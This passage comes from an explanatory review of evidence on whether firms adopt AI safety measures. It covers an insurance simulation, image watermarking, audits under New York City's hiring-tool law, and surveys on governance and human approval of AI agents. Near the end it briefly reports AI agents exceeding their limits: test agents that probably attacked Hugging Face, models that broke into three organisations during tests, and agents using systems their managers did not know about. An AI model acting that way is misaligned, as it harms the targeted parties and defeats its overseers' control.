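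These games are therefore better evidence about the language models than about firms. They could still be useful to a company or regulator that plans to ask a language model for compliance advice, since the advice might depend on the model. Researchers would have to repeat the games with current models, because both date from 2024.

### Simulated firms that can buy insurance

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of 300 firms in 11 industries. Of these firms, 197 are small, 69 medium and 34 large. Over 300 simulated days, Qwen3-8B, a small language model, decides for each firm whether to buy AI from one of four vendors and whether to insure against the AI's mistakes. It makes these decisions using a summary of the firm's finances, contracts, past losses and neighbours' choices.

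The accidents are partly based on real AI behaviour. In a closed environment, an AI agent carried out office tasks such as tidying folders and drafting emails, 68,058 times in all. A program checked for mistakes, and a formula converted them into financial losses.

The researchers ran the market with and without insurance, keeping the firms and the AI's mistakes the same. They repeated this with three random seeds, the starting numbers that determine chance events in a simulation. By the end, 84.38% of firms used AI when insurance was available, compared with 74.97% when it was not.

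| Seed | Gap in AI adoption at the end | Average gap over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 5.9 points | 26.1 points |
| 77 | 13.4 points | 30.1 points |
| 202 | 8.9 points | 29.4 points |

With only three pairs of runs, the 95% interval for the final gap is about 0 to 19 percentage points. The average gap is much larger than the final one, so most of the effect was that insured firms adopted AI sooner.

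The simulation measures whether firms adopt AI and buy insurance, and 82% of firms were insured by the end. It doesn't measure whether they adopt mitigations, because firms can't buy a filter, monitor the AI or require human approval. Yuan and colleagues also hold *moral hazard* constant, meaning that firms can't become less careful once they have insurance, and insurers can't reward firms for monitoring. So the simulation doesn't show whether insured firms would take more precautions or fewer, which is the question that matters most for safety.

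Insurance protected the firms in the simulation. Across the three runs, 13 went bankrupt without it and 4 with it. But it seems to have increased the total damage. Without insurance, firms bore $4.64 million in losses large enough to claim for. With it, they bore $3.08 million, and insurers paid another $4.70 million. If the figures cover the same kinds of loss, the total rose by about two-thirds, as one would expect when firms adopt AI earlier and no more safely.

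The researchers also built part of the result into the simulation. Accidents raise a firm's "panic", insurance lowers it, and panic makes a firm less willing to use AI. The direction of the effect is unsurprising, and its size depends on numbers the researchers chose. Some of the tests meant to show the simulation is realistic only confirm that the program works as written. For example, one shows that firms considered three of the four vendors, which is the limit the program sets. Running the simulation with more random seeds would give a more precise answer for these invented firms, but it wouldn't show whether real firms behave the same way.

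Insured firms also signed longer contracts with AI vendors, averaging about 198 days compared with 170 for uninsured firms. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a firm that can't easily leave its vendor has less reason to monitor it. Insurance could therefore reduce monitoring by lengthening contracts, but the simulation can't test this because its firms can't monitor vendors.

### Choosing between safer and cheaper AI

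The insurance simulation lets firms choose between AI products that differ in safety. The vendor Alpha charges the most, and its mistakes cost the least. Delta charges less than half as much, but the same mistakes cost 69% more.

| Vendor | Fee | Losses multiplied by | Reputation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 2,800 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Beta | 2,200 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Gamma | 1,600 | 1.10 | 0.63 |
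| Delta | 1,200 | 1.05 | 0.62 |

Alpha and Beta ended up with the largest market shares when insurance was available. This might mean the firms were willing to pay for safety. But these vendors also had the best reputations, and the program shows firms the vendors with better reputations more often. Nobody varied the safety of a product while keeping everything else the same.

None of the experiments described here gives real managers or buyers a choice between AI products that differ in safety. A researcher could do this by showing people who buy software for travel agencies two chatbots at a time, with randomly chosen prices, reply times and failure rates. Their choices would show how much more they would pay, and whether they would accept slower replies, to get fewer mistakes. Adding an independent test result to some of the offers would show whether buyers trust a vendor's own claims.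 The buyers would need to spend a real budget, because in a questionnaire they can choose the safer chatbot without paying for it.

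## Adoption observed from outside: labels, audits and public disclosures

Some safety measures leave traces that anyone can look for. An AI-made picture may carry a hidden watermark, and an employer may post an audit of its hiring software on its website. Researchers who look for these traces can study real firms without relying on what managers tell them. But when they find no trace, it is hard to know what that means.

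### Marks on AI-generated images

A firm that offers an AI image generator can mark its pictures in two ways. A *machine-readable mark* is hidden in the file, where software can recognise it. A *visible label* is a logo or caption on the picture. The EU's AI Act requires firms to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated output and to disclose *deep fakes*, which are AI-made images that could pass for authentic. The definition covers places as well as people, so a travel agency's realistic AI picture of an existing beach could count.

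In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators. Forty came from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and ten came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The EU duties did not yet apply, so the results mostly describe what firms did voluntarily.

The researchers made at least two pictures with each generator, one of "A PhD student" and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. In the few cases where a generator refused to draw Trump, they asked for a flood in Maastricht instead. They then searched the files for marks and read the documentation and any public code. They counted a generator as having a machine-readable mark if they detected one or found one described in its documentation.

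| Kind of generator | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Of these, found in only some pictures | Visible label, always applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on the firm's own model | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Runs on another firm's model | 15 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Own brand, underlying model not disclosed | 15 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) | 5 | 4 (8%) |

The 38% probably overstates how much protection the marks give. Six of the 19 generators relied only on *metadata*, text stored alongside the picture. Anyone can delete it, and social media sites often strip it automatically. Without those six, the share falls to 26%.

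The same figure could understate how many firms use marks. The researchers could detect only marks that have a public detector, so they would have missed an undisclosed mark of an unusual kind. Some generators had no download button, and saving a picture another way may have removed its metadata.

The 8% figure for visible labels doesn't reflect that some large firms block requests for obvious deep fakes, which may protect the public better than a label. A generator that refuses to draw Trump and doesn't label its other pictures is counted the same as one that draws him without a label.

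### Who marks their pictures

Eight of the ten generators that run on their firm's own model had a machine-readable mark, compared with 11 of the other 40 (28%). Most of the firms behind those 40 are deployers.

Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large firms mark AI pictures partly for their own benefit. Google and X run platforms that unmarked AI pictures could clutter, and training on AI-made data can make AI models worse. Like the firm with 40% of the market in the earlier example, these firms receive some of the benefit that would otherwise go to others.

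Firms may also find it easier to mark pictures from a model they control. Microsoft's Bing Image Creator is some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because it runs on OpenAI's model and still marks its pictures. But Microsoft is also large and runs a search engine, and a sample of 50 is too small to separate these explanations.

Some firms may be marking their pictures without having decided to. Eight generators used an *invisible watermark*, a pattern in the pixels that software can detect, but only Google and Stability AI mentioned it in their documentation. In the other six, the researchers found a watermark from an open-source tool that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use with their popular models. Leonardo.Ai, which appears in the sample twice, had no watermark on pictures from its own model but had one on some pictures its service made with Black Forest Labs' models.

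However, the original developer's marks are often lost before deployment. Many generators that used the same two companies' models had no detectable watermark, and only two of the ten on Hugging Face had any mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore recommend building robust marks into the models themselves. Output would then be marked unless the deployer made the effort to remove the mark.

Visible labels did not spread in the same way. Nine generators used one in some form, but five of them let users remove it, two through a setting and three through a paid plan. For those three, the label earns the firm money by giving customers who dislike it a reason to subscribe. Rijsbosch and colleagues think large firms avoid visible labels because they spoil the picture, not because they are expensive or difficult to add.

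All nine generators put the label on every picture, including the one of the PhD student. Labelling only deep fakes would require software that recognises them, which could be expensive for a small firm. A small travel agency would probably find it easier to label all its AI-made pictures, but it might worry that a label on a picture of a beach would put customers off the holiday.

### A law for employers that use hiring software

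New York City's Local Law 144 regulates deployers directly. It bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

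The main figure in these audits is the *impact ratio*, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish poor results and still comply.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered.

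For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers recruited 155 students to act as job seekers and look for the audits on the websites and job pages of 391 employers. The students searched in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
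| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell University students, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. It may also overstate how common posting is, because the researchers had found 14 employers with posted audits in an earlier search and added them to the list from which they drew the sample. If all 14 stayed on the list, about 11 would be expected in the sample by chance, and they could account for most of the 18 audits.

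However, the students missed some audits. The researchers wrote to the employers and received 26 replies, two of which included an audit the students had not found. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

### What a missing audit means

An employer that has posted no audit has not necessarily broken the law. *Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for a missing audit, and the right-hand column below shows how the law's requirements apply to each.

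| Why the student found nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if its tool is covered |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit and keeps it private | Yes |
| It notifies candidates by email or post | Not as far as the notice is concerned |
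| It has posted the audit somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the audit must be clearly visible |

The researchers call the resulting uncertainty *null compliance*. Outsiders can count the employers that have complied but not those that haven't, because they don't know how many employers the law covers. The 14 posted audits would mean a compliance rate of 70% if the law covered 20 of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, and 7% if it covered 200.

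Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This may be true, but it is also the easiest answer to give. Another employer said that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them for jobs in New York City. In a count of posted audits, a firm like this looks the same as one that ignores the law.

A later and much longer search, reported in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), had found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500 by November 2024. The paper cites an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications. These figures don't show how many companies are breaking the law, because the law doesn't cover software that merely stores applications. A company can also stay outside the law by telling recruiters to give the software's score no more weight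 than an interview, and an outsider can't check whether the recruiters do so.

### What employers chose to publish

Employers have a reason to hide bad audit results. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 could give a regulator or a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination claim, which could cost far more than a fine under Local Law 144. In *Null Compliance*, only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed its audit, which showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, before the students began searching. This evidence is consistent with employers hiding bad results, but it can't show how often they do.

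Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one position. They report that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This may still be consistent with the earlier finding. The reports in *Null Compliance* averaged about 30 ratios each, so if 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8 at random, about half of the reports would contain at least one.

Missing information makes the ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, adding 20 applicants of unknown sex could move the ratio of 0.8 in either direction. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have advanced 40 of 120 women, and the ratio would be 0.67. If all 20 were women and the tool advanced them, the ratio would be 1.

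Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for every audit that gave the necessary figures. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

An employer can also meet the requirement with an audit that contains little or none of its own data, because the law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. When there is too little real data, auditors can use test data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. This is a real-market example of the proxy compliance that the earlier model of AI providers and deployers predicted.

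Posting audits also did not clearly become more common after some employers started. The law requires a new audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 audits following only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Since they found 44 reports in total, at most 19 date from 2024. Some employers may have stopped using the tool or posted a new audit after the search ended. Others posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, replacing it, so a researcher who looked later would see only the new audit and couldn't tell whether the employer had complied the year before.

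### How the city looked for violations

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Several of these may concern the same company, so the count doesn't imply that 17 companies had broken the law.

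Both reviews started with companies that had posted something. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 came from lists of published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. An employer could therefore attract a review by posting a flawed audit, but would not appear on the lists if it posted nothing. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so their firm benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

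For employers that posted nothing, the city relied mainly on complaints. The state's auditors tested the complaint process by calling the city's helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants who don't know that an employer uses a hiring tool also have no reason to complain.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of the department told a city council committee that the department had not received a significant number of complaints, had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first approach". In response to the state's review, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but waiting for complaints produces little evidence of whether firms comply.

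The fines are too unlikely to deter employers much. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single violation. If an employer has a one in a thousand chance of paying it, the expected cost is about $550 a year. Hiding a bad audit could easily be worth more than that.

The city has agreed to adopt 10 of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including checking each year whether employers have renewed their audits. It declined to look into why there were so few complaints, to search for violations beyond those in complaints, or to fully investigate the potential problems the state had found. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to search for violations proactively, but the state's auditors concluded that the department has this power and rarely uses it.

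A state audit found a similar weakness in New York City's oversight of its own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to disclose which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson pointed to a record number of tools in the latest annual report, but the number could have risen because agencies used more tools or because they reported more of them.

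### Promises and published policies

Studies of AI providers face the same difficulty in telling what companies do from what they publish. Several leading companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and in 2025 Wang and colleagues assessed how well the companies had kept them. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* cites their study as evidence that partial compliance is widespread and that companies use marketing to report on their commitments.

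An outsider can usually give a company credit only for what it discloses, so a company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes little may look worse than one that tests less but publicizes more. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, but this count does not show whether the companies follow their frameworks.

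Researchers may lack the access they need to check what companies disclose. Burnat and Davidson, who wrote *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, have also documented how X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta restrict automated access to their platforms, which prevents outsiders from verifying some of those companies' disclosures. Most deployers are even less visible. A travel agency has probably published no safety framework, so a study based on public documents would score it zero whether or not its chatbot had good filters.

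### Which measures spread

| Measure | Observed adoption | Who notices it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark on AI pictures | 19 of 50 generators | Software that looks for it |
| Visible label that users can't remove | 4 of 50 generators | Every customer |
| Posted audit of a hiring tool | 18 of 391 employers | Regulators, lawyers and a few applicants |

The first two rows cover the same 50 generators, so they are comparable. Firms were much more willing to adopt a cheap mark that customers don't notice than a label that customers see and dislike. The audits aren't comparable with either, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers needed an audit.

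A safety measure's visibility can encourage or discourage its adoption. An agency whose corporate client wants a person to approve refunds has a reason to show that it requires this. A firm whose customers want clean pictures has a reason to remove the AI label, and an employer that expects a lawsuit has a reason to hide its audit.

Safety measures seem to spread more easily when a supplier provides them. Six image generators carried a watermark that came with an open-source tool, though few of their developers would have chosen it for its own sake. *Null Compliance* found 18 audits, only 13 of them distinct, because some employers posted the same audit as the vendor of their hiring tool. But a supplier's measure can be weaker than it looks. The watermark may be missing from some of a model's pictures, and an applicant may learn little about an employer from a vendor's audit.

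Filters, human approval and access limits are much harder for outsiders to count because there is less public evidence of them. Published code can show that a programmer included a filter, but not whether the filter is switched on for customers. A company that runs the software can see more. Anthropic, for example, counted how many sessions of its coding assistant began without approval requests.

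Researchers could learn more by testing chatbots directly, though a refusal alone wouldn't show which company's safety measure had worked. If a travel agency's chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the refusal probably comes from the provider's model. A better test would be to ask for a refund that the agency's rules forbid and send the same request to the provider's model without the agency's software. If the model agrees and the agency's chatbot refuses, the agency has added a working safety measure, though it could be a written instruction to the model instead of a filter.

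## What firms report in surveys

Surveys of firms' staff cover many more mitigations than outside checks do. Outsiders can look for a watermark or a posted audit, but they can't see whether a travel agency logs its chatbot's conversations or makes an employee approve each refund. The agency's staff can, though their answers depend on what they know about their employer and are willing to admit.

### Four large surveys

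Researchers from Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture surveyed 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024 for *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024). "Responsible AI" is the usual business term for policies and mitigations that reduce harm from AI. Every organisation had annual revenue of at least $500 million, and every respondent was a senior executive with some knowledge of their organisation's decisions on responsible AI.

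The researchers gave each organisation two scores from 0 to 100:

- The *organisational* score covers policies, training and procedures. On each of eight questions, the executive picked one of five descriptions, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points. On governance, for example, the lowest description was having no model specific to responsible AI, and the highest was a fully working one that also covered business partners.
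- The *operational* score covers mitigations, such as defences against attacks. The executive reported how far the organisation had put each measure into practice. A measure in full operation earned 100 points, and anything less earned nothing.

Nine percent of organisations reached the top bracket (87.5 or higher) on the organisational score, but only 0.8% did on the operational score, and none did on both. The average operational score was about 35, and 7% of organisations had no measure in full operation.

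Part of this gap is probably the difference between adopting measures on paper and enforcing them, but the scoring makes it look larger. An organisation that had half finished everything could score 50 on policies and 0 on mitigations. The top bracket is also easier to reach for policies, where the best answer to four questions and the second-best answer to the other four is enough. For mitigations, at least seven of every eight measures must be in full operation, including any the organisation has little use for.

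Executives who named more risks reported lower operational scores. The questionnaire listed measures only for the risks an executive had called relevant, so someone who named one risk and dealt with it could outscore someone who named six and dealt with four.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes a survey of about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in them. The average score was 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, up from 2.0 a year earlier. About 30% of organisations reached level 3 or higher in strategy, in governance, and in controls on *AI agents*, systems that take actions instead of only answering questions. For almost every kind of risk, more respondents called the risk relevant than reported doing anything about it.

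The rise in the average score from 2.0 to 2.3 is hard to interpret. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes the earlier survey, in which more than 750 leaders answered questions on four areas. The 2026 survey added a fifth area, controls on AI agents. Organisations scored poorly there, which probably lowered the average, so scores in the original four areas may have risen by more than 0.3. But about a third fewer people responded in 2026, and a change in who answered could have moved the average in either direction.

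Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025, all at organisations that already used AI every day. Of these leaders, 21% reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The report prints the wording of many of its questions but not this one. In a later article, Deloitte (2026) gave examples of what mature governance includes: limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring, and records of everything they do. The respondents may have had something less demanding in mind.

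In the same survey, only 23% of organisations used agents at least moderately. The 21% with mature governance could include anywhere from none of these organisations to about 91% of them.

ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 professionals in those fields. It published further results from the poll in *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026).

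| Topic | Answers |
|---|---|
| Human oversight of AI actions | 36%: people approve most actions beforehand; 26%: people review some afterwards; 11%: people step in only after an alert; 20%: don't know |
| Time needed to halt an AI system after a security incident | 32%: within an hour; 7%: longer; 56%: don't know |
| Disclosing the use of AI in work products | 18%: required and enforced; 20%: required but not consistently enforced; 32%: not required |
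| AI policy | 38%: formal and comprehensive; 30%: limited; 25%: none |

Only the third row distinguishes having a rule from enforcing it. Fewer than half of the respondents whose organisations require disclosure say that the rule is enforced. The first row doesn't make this distinction, so the 36% will include organisations where people approve nearly everything without looking, as the users of Anthropic's coding assistant seemed to do.

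### What counts as mature

Several of these surveys, and ISACA's separate *State of Cyber* report, give a share of "mature" organisations or a similar figure. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (2026) summarises the ISACA report.

| Survey | What an organisation needed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Level 3 or higher in governance | About 30% |
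| Deloitte | A mature model for governing agents | 21% |
| Reuel and colleagues, policies | At least 87.5 out of 100 across eight questions | 9% |
| ISACA, in Infosecurity Magazine | Mature, formal instructions for handling AI incidents | 3% |
| Reuel and colleagues, mitigations | At least 87.5% of relevant measures in full operation | 0.8% |

The highest figure is almost forty times the lowest. Measuring change over time requires the same question and the same kind of respondent, so the first and last rows don't show that maturity grew fortyfold between 2024 and 2026, and the first two don't show that it grew by half in a few months.

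Survey figures on AI policies depend on what counts as a policy. According to KBI.Media's *New ISACA Research*, 28% of organisations had an AI policy in ISACA's 2025 poll of 3,029 professionals. ISACA compares this with the 38% that had a formal, comprehensive policy in 2026. Chance would rarely change the results of polls this large by more than two or three points, so the increase is probably not due to chance alone. But another 30% had a limited policy in 2026, so 68% had some kind of policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* reports that fewer than half of organisations in the 2026 poll have any form of AI safety or security policy, although its own figures add up to 68%.

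ISACA's survey counts people rather than organisations. If two large banks with AI policies each employed 50 of the respondents, and 100 small firms without policies each employed one, half the respondents would report a policy, but only about 2% of the organisations would have one.

### Who answers

Respondents may not know the answer. In ISACA's poll, only 20% reported a process for shutting down or overriding an AI system, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented one. Leaving out the people who don't know can make the results look better. It would raise the share reporting that people approve most AI actions beforehand from 36% to 45%. For a measure that staff have to carry out, "don't know" is sometimes close to "no", because an auditor who has never heard of the shutdown procedure can't start it in an emergency.

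Executives may also overestimate how well controls work. Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026) compares 165 engineers and other "builders" with engineering leaders, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Monte Carlo sells data and AI monitoring software, so it benefits if companies worry about what their managers can't see.

| Control applied to AI agents | Leaders who report it | Builders who report it |
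|---|---|---|
| Reviews after incidents | 69% | 62% |
| Defined service targets | 62% | 54% |
| Automatic rollback or a kill switch | 62% | 52% |

All three differences point the same way, but the survey had only 260 respondents, about 95 of them leaders. With groups of that size, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more about one time in nine. The most senior leaders' answers are better evidence of misplaced confidence. Of these leaders, 82% reported clear authority to intervene, yet 50% had already discovered an agent using data or systems that they didn't know about.

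Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may choose answers that sound responsible, so they kept responses anonymous and used indirect questions to reduce this bias. But companies that are proud of their work on responsible AI are probably more willing to answer 39 questions about it, even when responses are anonymous.

Surveys would be more useful if they asked more concrete questions. Anyone who has seen the firm's policy is likely to answer yes to "Do people approve your AI's actions?" It is harder to answer "How many of the AI's proposed actions did somebody refuse last month?" without looking it up, and an answer of zero would be informative.

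### The reasons firms give

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the most common barrier to responsible AI was a lack of knowledge and training, which nearly 60% of respondents named, up from 51% a year earlier. Tight budgets were also among the largest barriers. Reuel and colleagues found smaller shortages in 2024, when about 20% of organisations lacked enough people in each of several fields, such as AI security and law, and 32% lacked enough people who could design AI around its human users.

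The skills shortage that firms report is partly a matter of cost. An agency with no engineer could hire one, but doesn't because a safety filter isn't worth an engineer's salary to it. A manager may find it more comfortable to report a lack of training than to say that protecting customers isn't profitable. If so, free training would increase adoption less than the surveys suggest.

Only 13.4% of the executives Reuel and colleagues surveyed agreed that responsible AI slows down innovation, while 49.3% saw it as a way to increase revenue. But in the Monte Carlo survey, 64% of respondents, and 75% of developers and engineers, said their organisation had deployed agents before it felt fully prepared. These findings are compatible, since an executive can think that safety and speed go together and still approve a launch before the monitoring is ready. The surveys also took place two years apart,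 and agents raise new problems.

Unclear responsibility is harder to measure. In the survey by Reuel and colleagues, 88% of organisations believed that the developers of the underlying models, not "end-users", should reduce the risks of generative AI. Reuel and colleagues interpret this as deployers passing responsibility up the supply chain. That would be the reverse of the backfiring that Laufer and colleagues describe, in which the provider leaves the safety work to the firm that adapts its model. However, 72% also said that employees and end-users are critical to finding and reducing risks like false answers and data leaks. Many executives must have agreed with both statements, so they probably think deployers have some part to play. "End-users" could also mean customers and staff instead of the organisation itself.

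Responsibility can be unclear inside a firm too. When ISACA asked who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm, 28% named the board or top executives, 18% the head of technology and 13% the head of security, while 20% didn't know. McKinsey found that organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI scored 2.6 on average, compared with 1.8 for those without one. The gap is larger than the whole sample's improvement in a year. But governance is one of the five areas that make up the score, so appointing an owner may raise the score directly. Evidence that organisations with a clear owner also had fewer accidents would be more convincing.

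Many surveys ask firms what stops them from using more AI, rather than how they decide on safety measures. Confluent, which sells software for moving data between systems, surveyed 4,625 IT leaders. Help Net Security's *Most agentic AI projects in production have stalled over data problems* (2026) lists the four main obstacles they reported to expanding the use of agents: skills and readiness (69%), unreliable models (68%), data problems (66%) and governance, risk and compliance (65%). The figures are too close together to show which matters most, but they suggest that weak safeguards can limit how much AI a firm uses.

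Some firms respond by giving agents less important work. In July 2025, on behalf of the software company Workato and Amazon Web Services, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 leaders. Fortune (2025) reports that 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks and 39% restricted them to supervised or less important work. These are access limits, but a survey about filters and monitoring might record such a firm as having no mitigations.

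### Large firms and small ones

Most of these surveys leave out small firms. Reuel and colleagues excluded organisations with revenue below $500 million, and Monte Carlo's respondents all worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

The surveys that do cover company size mostly measure spending. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, organisations that invested at least $25 million in responsible AI scored much higher than others. That would be 5% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but 0.25% for one with $10 billion. The big spenders are therefore probably big companies, and their higher scores could come from the spending, their size or having more staff to write policies.

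Large firms don't always plan to spend heavily, however. In McKinsey's earlier survey, companies with revenue above $10 billion were about as likely to plan the highest level of investment as the lowest. This fits the earlier theory that a large market share leads a firm to adopt a measure only if it gets back enough of the shared benefit.

If small firms adopt fewer safety measures, as the fixed costs of many measures would suggest, these surveys overstate adoption by the average firm. They overstate it less for the average customer, because large firms serve more people. A survey of large companies could therefore give a regulator a reasonably good estimate of how many travellers deal with a monitored chatbot, but not of how many travel agencies need help with monitoring.

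### Inside twelve companies

Interviews can show how a barrier works, which checkbox answers can't. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about using AI to develop software. Seven of the companies had more than 1,000 employees, and three had fewer than 100.

At seven companies, the most advanced AI in everyday use was an assistant that helped programmers write, explain and debug code. Four let agents carry out limited tasks, such as reviewing a change to the code, and one used several agents together. Staff at four of the 12 companies had tried out more advanced systems that their company hadn't put into everyday use. The interviewees described four obstacles:

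- The information an agent needs is scattered across code, documents and departments, and there is too much of it for the agent to use at once.
- Agents do worse on a company's own programming languages, tools and rules, which rarely appear in their training data.
- An agent's behaviour varies, and tests can catch particular errors but can't establish that the result is what the company wanted.
- Confidential data often can't leave the company's premises, so the company has to run a smaller and less capable model there.

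The last obstacle is an example of a safety measure making the AI less useful. The third explains why companies kept human review. All four companies that gave agents limited tasks required a person to verify the results, and one company in a safety-regulated industry required two people to review code. One of the four, a safety-regulated company, had built experimental agents that drafted risk assessments but left the final evaluation to a person. Its staff must know a tool's weaknesses before relying on it for safety work, and nobody could document the limits of a system that behaves unpredictably.

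Agents can produce more work than people can check, and two interviewees described complex or unusual tasks for which writing the code themselves was faster than checking the AI's version line by line. These firms kept human approval and used less AI, whereas a firm in the race model would skip the approval.

This may be less common outside software development. Programmers reviewed each other's code long before they had AI, and software that fails its tests usually gets sent back. A travel agency has no similar habit of checking replies to customers. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues also recruited people through professional networks, which favoured those who already knew about AI, and they relied on the interviewees' own accounts. Companies in a research partnership paid for part of the work.

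### From July to August 2026

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat, which asked about human review of changes to the live systems a business runs on. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said that they let some of these changes go ahead on automated test results alone, or were building systems to allow this within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

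Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 19-point gap between the July and August surveys. August's survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with agents. If July's had included 130 such people, random sampling would produce a gap that large about once in 700 tries. Even with only 30, it would do so less than 5% of the time.

The mix of respondents also changed. Both surveys were answered by VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, but August's included more people with the final say on buying AI (53%, up from 44%). This can't explain the fall, because these decision-makers were more likely in July to allow unreviewed changes or be working towards them. The figure was 88% for them and about 65% for everyone else, assuming decision-makers made up the same share of respondents at organisations with agents as in the whole survey. If each group had answered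 in August as it did in July, the overall figure would have risen to about 77%. Among decision-makers, it fell from 88% to 61%.

Other differences between the July and August respondents could matter more. The share using OpenAI's own tools for testing AI rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely change their testing tools that fast, so the August respondents may well have come from different kinds of company. The share who expected human review to be the fastest-growing kind of reliability spending barely changed, from 31% in July to 30% in August. It would probably have changed more if many organisations had just decided to keep human approval.

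The July figure might also have been unusually high. VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* (2026) reports 66% for an earlier round. If that is a share of organisations with agents, the fall from that round to August is only 10 points, which chance could explain. If it is a share of all respondents, as the wording suggests, the comparable August figure is 47%, and the fall is again 19 points.

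The timing is consistent with a reaction to the summer's incidents. In July, OpenAI found that agents it was testing had probably attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. A manager who read about either might well hesitate to let an agent change a live system without review. Plumb notes that the data don't establish a cause, and that a widely read essay by Anthropic's chief executive calling for slower AI development came out in September, too late to have had any effect.

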